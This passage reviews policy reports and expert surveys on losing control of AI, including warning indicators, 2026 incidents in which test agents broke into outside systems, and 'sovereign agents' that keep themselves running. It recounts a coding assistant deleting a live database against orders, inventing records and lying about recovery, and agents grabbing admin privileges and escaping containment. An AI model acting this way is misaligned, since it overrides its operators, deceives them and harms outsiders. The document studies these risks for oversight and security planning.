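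Somani and colleagues order their recommendations by the stages of an emergency, from detection to escalation to containment. They first recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Without agreed criteria, staff who find one of their company's AI systems running on a server the company doesn't own have to decide whether this is a bug or an emergency, with no clear threshold for calling anyone outside the company. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may no longer work once a system has gained control of significant resources, so a day of internal argument could leave it too late to contain the system.

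Governments should also consider mandatory incident reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing resources. Developers should rehearse their escalation procedures and prepare containment measures they can apply quickly. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but the RAND team doubts they would be enough.

The supporting evidence comes largely from tests, and Somani and colleagues share Gladstone's caution that models may behave differently in a test than in use. Such evidence would be weak support for a ban on training, but emergency planning requires much less evidence. The weakness of the advice is that it calls on governments only to "consider" mandatory reporting, which is how they would most likely learn that an emergency has begun.

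### Indications and warning

RAND found no agreement on which signs would best warn of a loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by IST in February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly propose choosing these signs through indications and warning, a method American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to get early notice of missile launches and troop deployments.

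Analysts first list what an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving ammunition towards a border. Each item on the list is an indicator. Evidence that one of these things is happening, such as a satellite photograph of the ammunition on its way, is an indication. Enough indications trigger a response that planners wrote in advance, so that nobody has to improvise in a crisis.

For AI, the indicators are behaviours that could signal movement towards loss of control, and the indications are documented cases in laboratories or in ordinary use. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators:

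- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised resource acquisition
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour

The list came out of four closed meetings between April and October 2025, plus interviews and two tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. AI companies and safety researchers took part, and the acknowledgements include three technical safety researchers, Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and Mary Phuong. The list is largely the safety field's worries in an intelligence format. It shows that security professionals find those worries usable, but it doesn't independently confirm them.

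One indicator is unauthorised resource acquisition, in which an AI system gets into restricted networks, gives itself higher permissions, manipulates people into helping it or copies data out to set itself up elsewhere. Suppose a company lets a coding assistant read one folder, and the logs show it trying an administrator's password on a different server. Security staff would record this as an indication, compare it with other cases and use the pattern to set a warning level.

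The levels run from 0, normal operation, to 5, where corrective measures have failed and harm is occurring at scale. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

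A 2025 incident shows how hard level 4 is to apply. A coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, invented more than 4,000 user records to cover the loss and falsely told its operators that they couldn't undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see both deception and a rudimentary form of self-preservation in this, and the case also involved concealment and measurable harm. The world reached level 4 over this quickly contained mishap if any one of these marks is enough, but was far from it if all of them are necessary.

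A more serious problem with the Cold War comparison is that military analysts had real wars to learn from, whereas nobody has yet observed an irreversible loss of control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could lead to one. An indicator is useful only if it appears much more often before a disaster than otherwise, and there is no record from which to estimate either frequency.

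An indicator is weaker evidence of coming loss of control if it would also appear in many safe futures, as a hypothetical calculation shows. The IST report argues that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make the risk a priority, so the calculation starts from 5 percent. If an indicator would appear in 90 percent of the futures that end in loss of control and in 60 percent of those that don't, seeing it raises the estimate only to 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6), or about 7 percent. If it would appear in just 10 percent of the safe futures, the estimate rises to about 32 percent. All seven indicators have already been observed somewhere, so one more example of deception probably changes the estimate little. A sharp rise in frequency, or several indicators together in one deployed system, would change it more.

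A period with few recorded cases would not be very reassuring, since some models change their behaviour when they detect a test. A shared way of recording cases is still worth having, because without one nobody could notice an increase. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make essentially this request, asking governments and companies to monitor the risk using common terms. They leave specific safeguards to later papers.

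### The break-ins of 2026

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out actions with little human oversight. Developers test how well their agents can hack by giving them targets in a closed environment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents stole passwords and access keys, according to *Guilty On Two Counts* (Hermes, 2026), an AI agent's half-joking blog review of a CNAS report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed that their agents had attacked real systems during security tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reported similar attacks, and agents from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba reportedly escaped too.

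*License to Kill*, by the market-research firm ABI Research, puts much of the blame for the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI. OpenAI had given its agents impossible tasks and rewarded them for task completion, so they had a reason to seek administrator privileges instead of reporting that they were stuck. Anthropic's September 2026 review of four of its own cases describes a different failure. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment.

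Whether these incidents were losses of control depends on the definition. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would probably cover them because, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, its definition requires only that an AI system operate beyond its intended scope. IST's own definition requires that operators be unable to prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. The developers failed to prevent these break-ins but could still switch the models off, so "near miss" is a better description. The incidents also don't fit IST's warning levels, which assume that tests have no effects outside the test environment. They happened in tests, which suggests level 1, but harmed outsiders, which suggests level 4.

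Many security professionals saw little new in this. In CyberScoop's *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), Mario Vuksan argues that nearly all of the year's agent incidents came through the software supply chain, the outside code that programs depend on, and had little to do with how capable the models were. Vuksan runs a company that sells supply-chain security, but his claim is specific enough to check. The experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) likewise think that familiar cybersecurity measures and policy choices can largely control the risk.

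They are probably right about these agents, which a properly isolated test network would have stopped. It is less clear how long that will remain true. The developers were measuring how good their models had become at breaking into computers, and a defence that depends on models being poor at this will weaken as they improve. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds deep flaws in both the labs' cybersecurity and the regulation of AI. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a known remedy does not help at a company that has no obligation to apply it.

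### Agents that keep themselves running

At the end of October 2026, CNAS published *Sovereign Agents: The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control*. Ben Hayum is the lead author, with Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, who had co-written the 2024 primer. The whole report is about loss of control, which the primer had treated as one factor in catastrophe.

As Hermes explains, Hayum and his colleagues, writing for CNAS, distinguish persistent agents from sovereign ones. Both operate outside human control, but a persistent agent has a fixed goal, such as finishing a hacking exercise, while a sovereign agent pursues its own survival indefinitely. At a minimum, a sovereign agent must be able to keep itself hosted on a computer and revise its own goals. "Expanded" sovereignty adds acquiring resources, spreading copies, coordinating them, resisting shutdown and self-improvement. The summer's agents were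 at most persistent. Hayum and his colleagues expect sovereign agents to be possible soon, if they are not already.

Others outside the safety field hold similar views. Dean Ball, who helped draft the AI Action Plan, published *On the Loose* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. It describes a similar concept, "self-sovereign" AI, from the computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues, and says today's frontier systems may already have the necessary abilities.

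An agent that rents one server and whose goals keep changing could meet the minimum definition, but it would hardly threaten the country. Irreversibility depends on the further abilities, above all the ability to spread faster than people can shut copies down. That ability depends partly on hardware. A frontier model needs expensive chips, which a data centre's owner would probably notice losing. A small model can hide on ordinary machines but is less capable.

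In 2024, CNAS proposed exploiting that dependence with AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

*Sovereign Agents* makes firmer requests than RAND does. It asks developers to name sovereign agents in their safety frameworks, test for them, and work with government agencies on kill switches and on test facilities with no outside connection. It also asks lawmakers to require transparency and incident reporting, and Congress to make whoever releases a sovereign agent liable for the harm it does. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works only if there is someone to sue. It would do little about an agent that a foreign intelligence service released,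 or one that had copied itself out of a bankrupt start-up.

The paper also recommends a public-private body modelled on the Conficker Working Group, in which companies and researchers worked together against a computer worm in 2009. The group kept the worm from receiving instructions by taking over the internet addresses it was going to contact. Conficker still survived on infected machines for years, even though it was a simple program that could not rewrite its own plans.

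### Six reports side by side

| Report | Main dangers | Loss of control | First request to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Disinformation, data harvesting, cyberattacks, biology, falling behind China | Not among its main threats | A White House technology council |
| CNAS primer, 2024 | New capabilities, technical failure, AI in complex systems, unsafe development | One ingredient | Separate catastrophic from existential risk |
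| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign backdoors, losing the race | Not listed, though it funds control research | Find and remove rules that hinder AI |
| Somani and colleagues, RAND, 2025 | Deception, self-preservation, replication | The subject | Agree on a definition and detection criteria |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, IST, 2026 | Seven warning behaviours | The subject | Monitor with indications and warning |
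| CNAS, *Sovereign Agents*, 2026 | Agents that sustain and spread themselves | The subject | Require transparency and incident reporting |

A report's first request is not always its most important. RAND's comes first because detection precedes containment, and the Action Plan's first action is a public consultation. The commission's entry is its headline request, which is not the first to appear in its 700-page report.

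These reports are not a representative sample. This section includes the commission's report and the Action Plan because they are major government statements, the 2024 primer because it covers catastrophe in general, and the other three because they cover loss of control. The selection therefore cannot show what share of security writing treats the danger as serious, and that share would appear to rise over time even if it had not. Most defence think-tank work on AI concerns other subjects, such as drones, chips and military procurement. The selection also excludes classified assessments, which may differ from anything public.

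### Did the incidents change the agenda?

The actions of lawmakers and institutions before July 2026 are better evidence of a trend. They show that attention to loss of control was growing well before any agent reached Hugging Face. IST's working group singled out the subject in April 2025. By November 2025, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook*, the term appeared in California's frontier AI law, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the safety policies of some developers. In March 2026, CNAS's *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* advised CAISI on the security of agents that run for long periods with little supervision.

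After the break-ins, the requests became more forceful. On July 23, members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which ABI Research treats as one of the breach's most significant outcomes. According to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, the act would require frontier companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models in an emergency. The other sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, separately introduced a bill to require reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. A year earlier, RAND had asked governments only to consider such reporting. Both proposals are still bills, and many bills never become law.

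New people also took up the subject. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes a Strategic Asset*, used the breakouts to argue for independent oversight of AI that governments now regard as a strategic asset. Panda (2026), a nuclear-policy specialist who had been following the summer's mishaps, wrote *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* about an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party deliberately provokes a war between two nuclear-armed states. In studies of this problem the third party is usually a smaller state or a terrorist group, but Panda asks what happens if it is a self-sovereign AI system.

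The incidents therefore seem to have made an existing concern more urgent and its remedies more concrete. They can't explain the whole change, because models were becoming more capable in the same months and work on a report as long as *Sovereign Agents* may have begun before July. IST's survey of national security practitioners closed just before the break-ins came to light. IST could measure how far opinion moved by repeating the survey with the same people.

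## Surveys of AI experts on risks and safeguards

Between 2023 and 2025, four research teams asked specialists in AI safety, governance and risk what they fear from advanced AI or what its developers should do about it. Respondents strongly supported assessing models before release, having outsiders check them and reporting what goes wrong. The surveys provide much less evidence on the measures that policymakers in Washington disagree about, because none of the teams asked about export controls, licensing or racing China.

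### Who answered, and what

The oldest survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, is now mainly of historical interest. Its 51 respondents answered in April and May 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and about half worked at the labs they were judging. The median response time was 11 minutes, or less than 15 seconds for each practice they rated.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, sought a wider range of expertise. Their 76 respondents included specialists in critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI safety specialists were still the largest group, at 38 percent, and only 8 percent worked in industry. The respondents judged whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk named in the European Union's AI Act, assuming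 that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

In AI policy, a threshold is a point fixed in advance beyond which a developer has to take further action, such as running extra tests or stopping. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 people. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and about a quarter of respondents worked in the public sector. The team also held a public consultation with 45 participants. The lead author, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had also led the 2023 survey.

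The most recent study is by Saeri and colleagues, who recruited 272 people in 37 countries. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some were invited, some were nominated by a colleague, and others volunteered.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Subject | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* | April–May 2023 | 51 of 92 invited | 50 practices for labs | Agreement, −2 to 2 |
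| Uuk and colleagues | August 2024 | 76 of 303 invited | 27 measures, four risks | Five-point agreement, then a choice of ten |
| Schuett and colleagues | September–October 2024 | 166 of 379 invited | 98 statements on thresholds | Agreement, −2 to 2 |
| Saeri and colleagues | September–November 2025 | 272 | 24 risks | Probabilities, revised over three rounds |

The samples overlap. At least eight respondents whom Uuk and colleagues name are also listed as authors on the 2026 paper by Saeri and colleagues, and most of that paper's authors sat on its panel. Uuk and two co-authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which later supported the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners.

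### The Delphi study and its probabilities

In the Delphi method, panellists see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. This is meant to provide the benefits of discussion without letting the most senior or confident people dominate. Of the 272 panellists, 214 finished all three rounds.

Suppose a panellist put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 40 percent, then learned that most of the panel had said about 15 percent and that several people had cited the backup systems in power grids. She could lower her estimate, or keep it and explain why the backups would fail.

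For each risk, the panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The headline figures are the panel's average for the catastrophic level over the five years to late 2030. In a "business as usual" scenario, where companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. In a second scenario, companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

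| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-replication | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals people did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The order near the top of the ranking is uncertain because the 95 percent intervals overlap considerably. The interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent, and the one for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0 to 21.6 percent.

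The 18 figures don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are not independent. A pathogen designed with AI, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If all the risks coincided completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be that of the likeliest, about 21 percent. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, it would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85 percent. The panel's answers are compatible with anything in between, and Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer that a catastrophe is probable.

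Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on how catastrophe is defined. The organisers raised the threshold for financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Some of the gap between these estimates and the survey's comes from the definitions, but Saeri and colleagues concede that specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

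The second scenario is harder to interpret because the organisers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague. A more exact description might have anchored the answers, but without one, each panellist imagined a different set of policies. The lower estimates show that the panel thinks some policies would help, but not which ones. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell by more than half, a larger proportion than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. The experts may think governments can reduce competitive pressure more easily than they can keep models from becoming dangerous, or the difference may be noise.

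The panel rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. When all panellists had to name their top three concerns, weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, though only 26.8 percent included it. That is about twice the 12.5 percent expected if panellists had picked three of the 24 risks at random.

### The most and least popular safeguards

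In the 2023 survey, assessing a model's risks before deployment had the highest average score, at 1.90 out of 2. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a criminal, manipulating people or seeking power, came next, at 1.88. Third-party audits and restrictions on how people can use a powerful model both scored 1.80, followed by red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses, at 1.76. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed with each of these five practices. Reporting safety incidents to governments and other labs came tenth, at 1.72.

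Uuk and colleagues got similar results from a broader group. The share who agreed that a measure would be effective varied with the kind of risk. It was 70 to 91 percent for reporting incidents and sharing security information, 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before deployment (which in their wording include dangerous-capability evaluations), 62 to 87 percent for third-party audits, and 66 to 75 percent for whistleblower protection. Almost two-thirds put audits among their ten preferred measures.

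The experts' comments were more reserved than the percentages. Several experts compared incident reporting to the system that has worked in aviation, where airlines report near misses as well as crashes. They pointed out that audits lack standard methods for many of the risks and depend heavily on the auditor's independence. Some suspected that a company assessing its own model would lean towards releasing it.

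The five practices with the lowest scores in 2023 were notifying other labs before deployment (0.44), avoiding jumps in capability (0.64), letting other labs' researchers scrutinise a model (0.72), notifying people whom a model would harm (0.89) and notifying a state actor before deployment (0.90). Four of these involve telling or showing outsiders something before release. Incident reporting, which also means telling governments and competitors, scored far higher, so respondents had no general objection to openness. They may have seen more value in a report of something that had gone wrong than in notice of a coming product. Registering large training runs with "an appropriate state actor" also had weak support, coming 43rd. The organisers suggest that respondents may not have known which state actor to imagine, because the survey deliberately left this open.

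Some measures did relatively badly with Uuk and colleagues' respondents, including identity checks on customers, "unlearning" (removing particular harmful knowledge from a trained model), and requiring developers to share safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). Critics said identity checks would not stop a state and cannot apply to models that people run on their own computers. Still, at least 91 percent of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

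### Ninety-eight percent and 92 percent

In a 2023 survey of 51 people, 50 (98 percent) wanted labs to commission third-party audits, and 47 (92 percent) wanted labs to pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The gap is only three people, so it may not be meaningful. Of the four respondents who did not support a pause, two were neutral.

This is a ceiling effect. When nearly everyone gives the highest answers, the scale can't show which of two popular measures they value more. For example, a respondent who thinks that audits might prevent a disaster and that bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) are merely a good idea can "strongly agree" with both, giving each a score of 2.

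Average scores help a little because they separate "strongly" from "somewhat". Audits ranked third with an average of 1.80 and pausing ranked sixteenth with 1.61, a difference of 0.19. Their standard errors, which indicate how much an average would vary between samples of this size, are 0.07 and 0.12. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.07² + 0.12²), or about 0.14. The difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error, and researchers usually look for about 2 times before treating a difference as real. This calculation is only approximate because the same people rated both practices.

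Risk assessment before deployment, at the top of the list, scored 1.46 points more than notifying other labs, at the bottom. That difference is about eight standard errors, so the survey can distinguish practices that nearly everyone in the sample wanted from those that many supported only weakly. It can't reliably rank the most popular practices, although the paper suggests that US regulators and legislators could use the findings to prioritise interventions.

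### Where information security ranks

Security-oriented authors would probably look first for practices that stop a rival from stealing a model. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* covers 50 practices, ten of which are relevant to this. The survey's organisers class six of the ten as information security, and the other four concern who works at a lab, what a model can access and where its weights go.

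| Practice | Rank | Mean | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for responding to security incidents | 8 | 1.74 | 38 of 39 |
| Protection against espionage | 15 | 1.63 | 37 of 38 |
| Sharing security information between labs | 20 | 1.49 | 35 of 38 |
| Compliance with security standards | 21 | 1.48 | 40 of 51 |
| Two people for every critical decision | 23 | 1.43 | 32 of 38 |
| Security that eventually matches intelligence agencies | 25 | 1.40 | 45 of 51 |
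| Background checks on board members and key staff | 32 | 1.33 | 31 of 38 |
| Containing models with dangerous capabilities | 33 | 1.33 | 41 of 51 |
| Tracking all copies of the weights | 35 | 1.31 | 30 of 39 |
| No open release of powerful models unless shown to be safe | 37 | 1.25 | 43 of 51 |

No security practice is in the top five, but these experts still cared about preventing theft. Only one of the 38 people who rated protection against espionage disagreed with it, and only one of 51 disagreed with third-party audits. Audits ranked 3rd and protection against espionage ranked 15th because more people strongly agreed with audits, 84 percent compared with 71 percent.

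A few respondents can also change a practice's rank by several places. Three respondents strongly disagreed that labs should comply with information security standards, and seven didn't know. If the three who disagreed had been neutral, the practice's average would have been 1.61 and it would have risen from 21st to 16th, just ahead of pausing.

The low score for tracking weights is hard to interpret. It was the only listed practice explicitly involving weights, but someone might want them well protected and still doubt that keeping a register of copies, which is one way to notice a theft, works. Eight of the 39 people who answered were neutral or didn't know.

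The low rank of containment is more striking in hindsight. The statement's example was isolating a model from outside networks, and that isolation failed in the break-ins of summer 2026. Treating a lab's internal use of a model like an external release ranked 45th, although those break-ins began in developers' own tests. Worrying more about release was reasonable in 2023, when models could do little on their own.

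Uuk and colleagues included one measure against theft, which was advanced information security to protect proprietary and unreleased weights. Experts had mixed views of it, and it is not among the eight priority measures. One called it a "no-brainer" and another a "bare minimum" that would do little to advance AI safety. A third observed that nobody had yet stolen such a model. Several thought the measure's value depended on how much more dangerous private models were than publicly downloadable ones.

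The way Uuk and colleagues chose their priorities also puts security measures at a disadvantage. A measure had to do well across all four kinds of risk, including bias and discrimination. Securing model weights does little to reduce bias, which mostly comes from legitimate use of a model. The list could therefore leave out even the best available defence against a foreign intelligence service.

Their trial run supports this explanation. In June 2024, 15 people at an AI safety conference rated an earlier list of 37 measures for their effect on overall risk, rather than on separate kinds of risk. The published list seems to follow the order of their ratings, since its first five and last five entries match the highest-rated and lowest-rated measures. Information security is seventh on the list. The sample is very small, but the ratings show how much a security measure's rank can depend on the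 risk respondents have in mind.

### Pausing, and the dispute over compute

Support for measures that restrain development varied, and was higher for pausing in response to a specific danger than for limiting the general pace. In 2023, pausing when a lab detects dangerous capabilities ranked 16th, only gradually increasing the compute used for the largest training runs ranked 41st, and avoiding jumps in capability ranked 49th.

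The thresholds survey shows the same preference in more detail. It included "capability thresholds", which combine what a model can do with the safeguards its developer has in place. The average response was only 0.50 on whether these thresholds should determine when to pause development, with unusually wide disagreement. It was 0.83 on pausing when a model crosses a capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place, and 1.27 on pausing when a model crosses a "red line", a capability so dangerous that no safeguard would make it acceptable.

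Support for telling the government also depends on the trigger. Schuett and colleagues found average support of 0.65 when a model exceeds a compute threshold, 1.04 for a capability threshold and 1.26 for a red line. The poor result for notifying a state actor in 2023 may therefore have arisen because the statement specified no trigger beyond the deployment of a "powerful" model.

The statement that some thresholds should use training compute produced the widest spread of answers in the survey and averaged 0.28, close to neutral. The alternatives to compute all scored above 1. Using compute to identify models that need further scrutiny had moderate support, at 0.68. Private-sector respondents averaged slightly below zero on that statement and everyone else averaged 0.79, an unsurprising gap, since companies would have to pay for the scrutiny.

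In the public consultation, supporters of compute thresholds said compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it, while opponents called it a poor guide to danger. Most of those who addressed the question wanted compute used only alongside something else.

The expert respondents agreed, with a score of 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks. This counts against Gladstone's illustrative ban on training above 10^25 FLOP.

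### Three objections and the replies

Critics can fairly say that these surveys mostly consulted people who already worried about AI. The organisers of the 2023 survey reply that the field is small and that their 92 invitations reached a large share of its leading experts. This is a good defence of having only 51 respondents, but it doesn't address the objection that worried people are more likely to enter the field. The organisers themselves recommend including engineers from aviation and nuclear power next time.

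Industry staff made up 17 percent of the people Uuk and colleagues invited, but less than half that share of those who answered. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that academics and nonprofit staff may be more concerned about AI. Their survey was also long and ran in August, and 29 people gave up partway through.

The 2023 survey is best read as leaving open whether lab employees support strict practices more than outsiders do. Stronger support from employees would ease the worry about bias, since they have more to lose. The paper reports average scores of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, but its item-by-item scores, averaged over the 50 practices, come to about 1.4 for both lab staff and academics. Lab staff scored lower than everyone else on pausing (1.36 against 1.91) and on security to match intelligence agencies (1.28 against 1.59). None of the differences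 on individual practices was statistically significant.

Vague wording is a more serious problem. Few people will oppose "appropriate safety restrictions" when each can decide what is appropriate. The organisers defend the resulting high agreement as "a feature, not a bug", because it identifies broadly supported ideas that others can make concrete. That is a reasonable first step, but it postpones the hard work of specifying, as a law must, who conducts an audit, what they may see and what happens when a model fails.

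The thresholds survey suggests that experts are more likely to reject statements that are more specific. Respondents firmly rejected having AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), preferring panels that include several groups. In 2023, by contrast, none of the 50 practices had a negative average. Some of the agreement in the thresholds survey means little, however. The statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" scored 1.47, but probably few people would argue for thresholds that quickly go out of date.

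The third objection is that respondents could support every measure without giving anything up. Uuk and colleagues partly addressed this by making them choose ten of the 27 measures. However, if everyone had chosen at random, each measure would have appeared on 37 percent of the lists, and the eight priority measures only had to exceed 40 percent. Almost two-thirds of respondents chose audits, which is clearly more than chance would produce, but a result just over 40 percent is very weak evidence that experts prioritize a measure.

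Respondents also did not have to consider what a measure would cost. Uuk and colleagues warn that agreement about a measure's effectiveness is not an endorsement of it. The warning is important because they told respondents to assume a competent regulator. Someone who expects Congress to create a slow and badly staffed agency could rate a measure as highly effective under that assumption and still oppose a bill to enact it.

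### Export controls, licensing and racing

None of the four questionnaires included a question on whether governments should restrict chip exports, require a licence to train or release a model, or try to beat China to more advanced AI. Some respondents raised the first two themselves. When Uuk and colleagues invited further ideas, the suggestions included export controls, model licensing, on-site inspections and criminal liability. In the consultation on thresholds, five people proposed making outside evaluation mandatory through licensing or certification. A few specialists therefore favour such measures, but the surveys did not measure how many others would have agreed.

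The measure closest to licensing is what Uuk and colleagues call "intolerable risk thresholds". A regulator or standards body would set limits on risk or capability, and a developer whose model crossed one would have to halt development and deployment immediately. Until then, the developer could proceed without the prior permission that licensing would require. Between 51 and 78 percent of respondents thought thresholds would be effective, depending on the risk.

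A mandatory audit could also become a kind of licence if models that failed it could not go on the market. One participant in the conference trial thought audits would be powerful only with such a ban, and only if someone defined acceptable risk. Respondents who supported audits may or may not have had a ban in mind.

The 2026 panel gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. This shows that specialists consider an AI race dangerous, but not that they want the United States to slow down. A person can consider a race dangerous and still think losing it would be worse, which is roughly the position of Gladstone's 2025 report.

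The organisers of the survey behind *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* also held a workshop while the survey was open. Participants were asked what stood in the way of agreed safety practices. They mentioned the fear that a less responsible developer would get ahead, and antitrust law, which can make companies wary of cooperating even on safety.

The Institute for Security and Technology's survey of security practitioners found near-consensus for mandatory cyber regulation. This comes closer to support for legislation, but it is not support for a licensing agency.

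## Protecting model weights from theft

Both groups want developers to guard their model weights, even though respondents to the 2023 survey ranked most security practices in the middle of the list. A single theft could damage what each group cares about most. They mainly disagree about how much secrecy good protection requires and whether some weights should be secret at all.

### What a thief gains

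Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

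Theft also ends the developer's control over how people use the model and whether its safeguards stay in place. The same security measures address the concerns of security analysts, who may worry most about the lost investment, and safety researchers, who may worry most about the lost safeguards.

Theft would also shorten any lead a country could use for safety work. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, estimated in August 2026 that American models were about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that a longer lead would make it easier to move computing power from automated AI research to safety work, and that protecting weights stops China from quickly erasing the lead. Suppose a company spends four months testing a finished model before release. If a rival steals the weights in the first week, it can use the model for nearly all of that time, so the delay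 mostly helps the rival.

Unreleased models are therefore the most valuable to steal, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* also argues. IFP adds that a model able to do AI research by itself would be especially tempting, because a thief could use it to train further models.

Safety advocates have adopted the security argument almost unchanged. In March 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) advised the White House to end the "free giveaway" of American frontier AI to adversaries. It also recommended giving AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they had verifiable defences against foreign theft.

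### How RAND built its security levels

Most proposals for protecting weights use RAND's security levels, which are popular with both national-security specialists and catastrophic-risk experts, partly because people from both groups helped to shape them. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six government security specialists, six from the security industry and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. In the acknowledgements, they thank the safety researcher Paul Christiano, as well as Chris Inglis and Anne Neuberger, who both held senior cybersecurity posts in the White House.

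The researchers defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the world's most capable states. They listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, including running unauthorised code, misusing passwords, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers and recruiting or threatening staff. Most of the 38 have worked against real systems. The researchers included a few others because experts thought them likely to emerge, or because several experts reported cases that were not public.

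Experts helped score how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it stops. For example, if an attack scored 1 for criminal gangs but 3 for a leading intelligence agency, the defence against it would first appear at security level 4. The researchers then adjusted the lists with the experts, so the levels reflect judgement as well as the scores.

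| Level | Meant to withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A restricted interface to the weights, elite outside testers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
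| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully disconnected network, supervision of everyone with access |

RAND writes that systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

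The higher levels rely on independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 9 percent (0.3²) at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5. But four layers that one administrator can switch off amount to a single layer, and an attacker who finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker server can bypass every layer.

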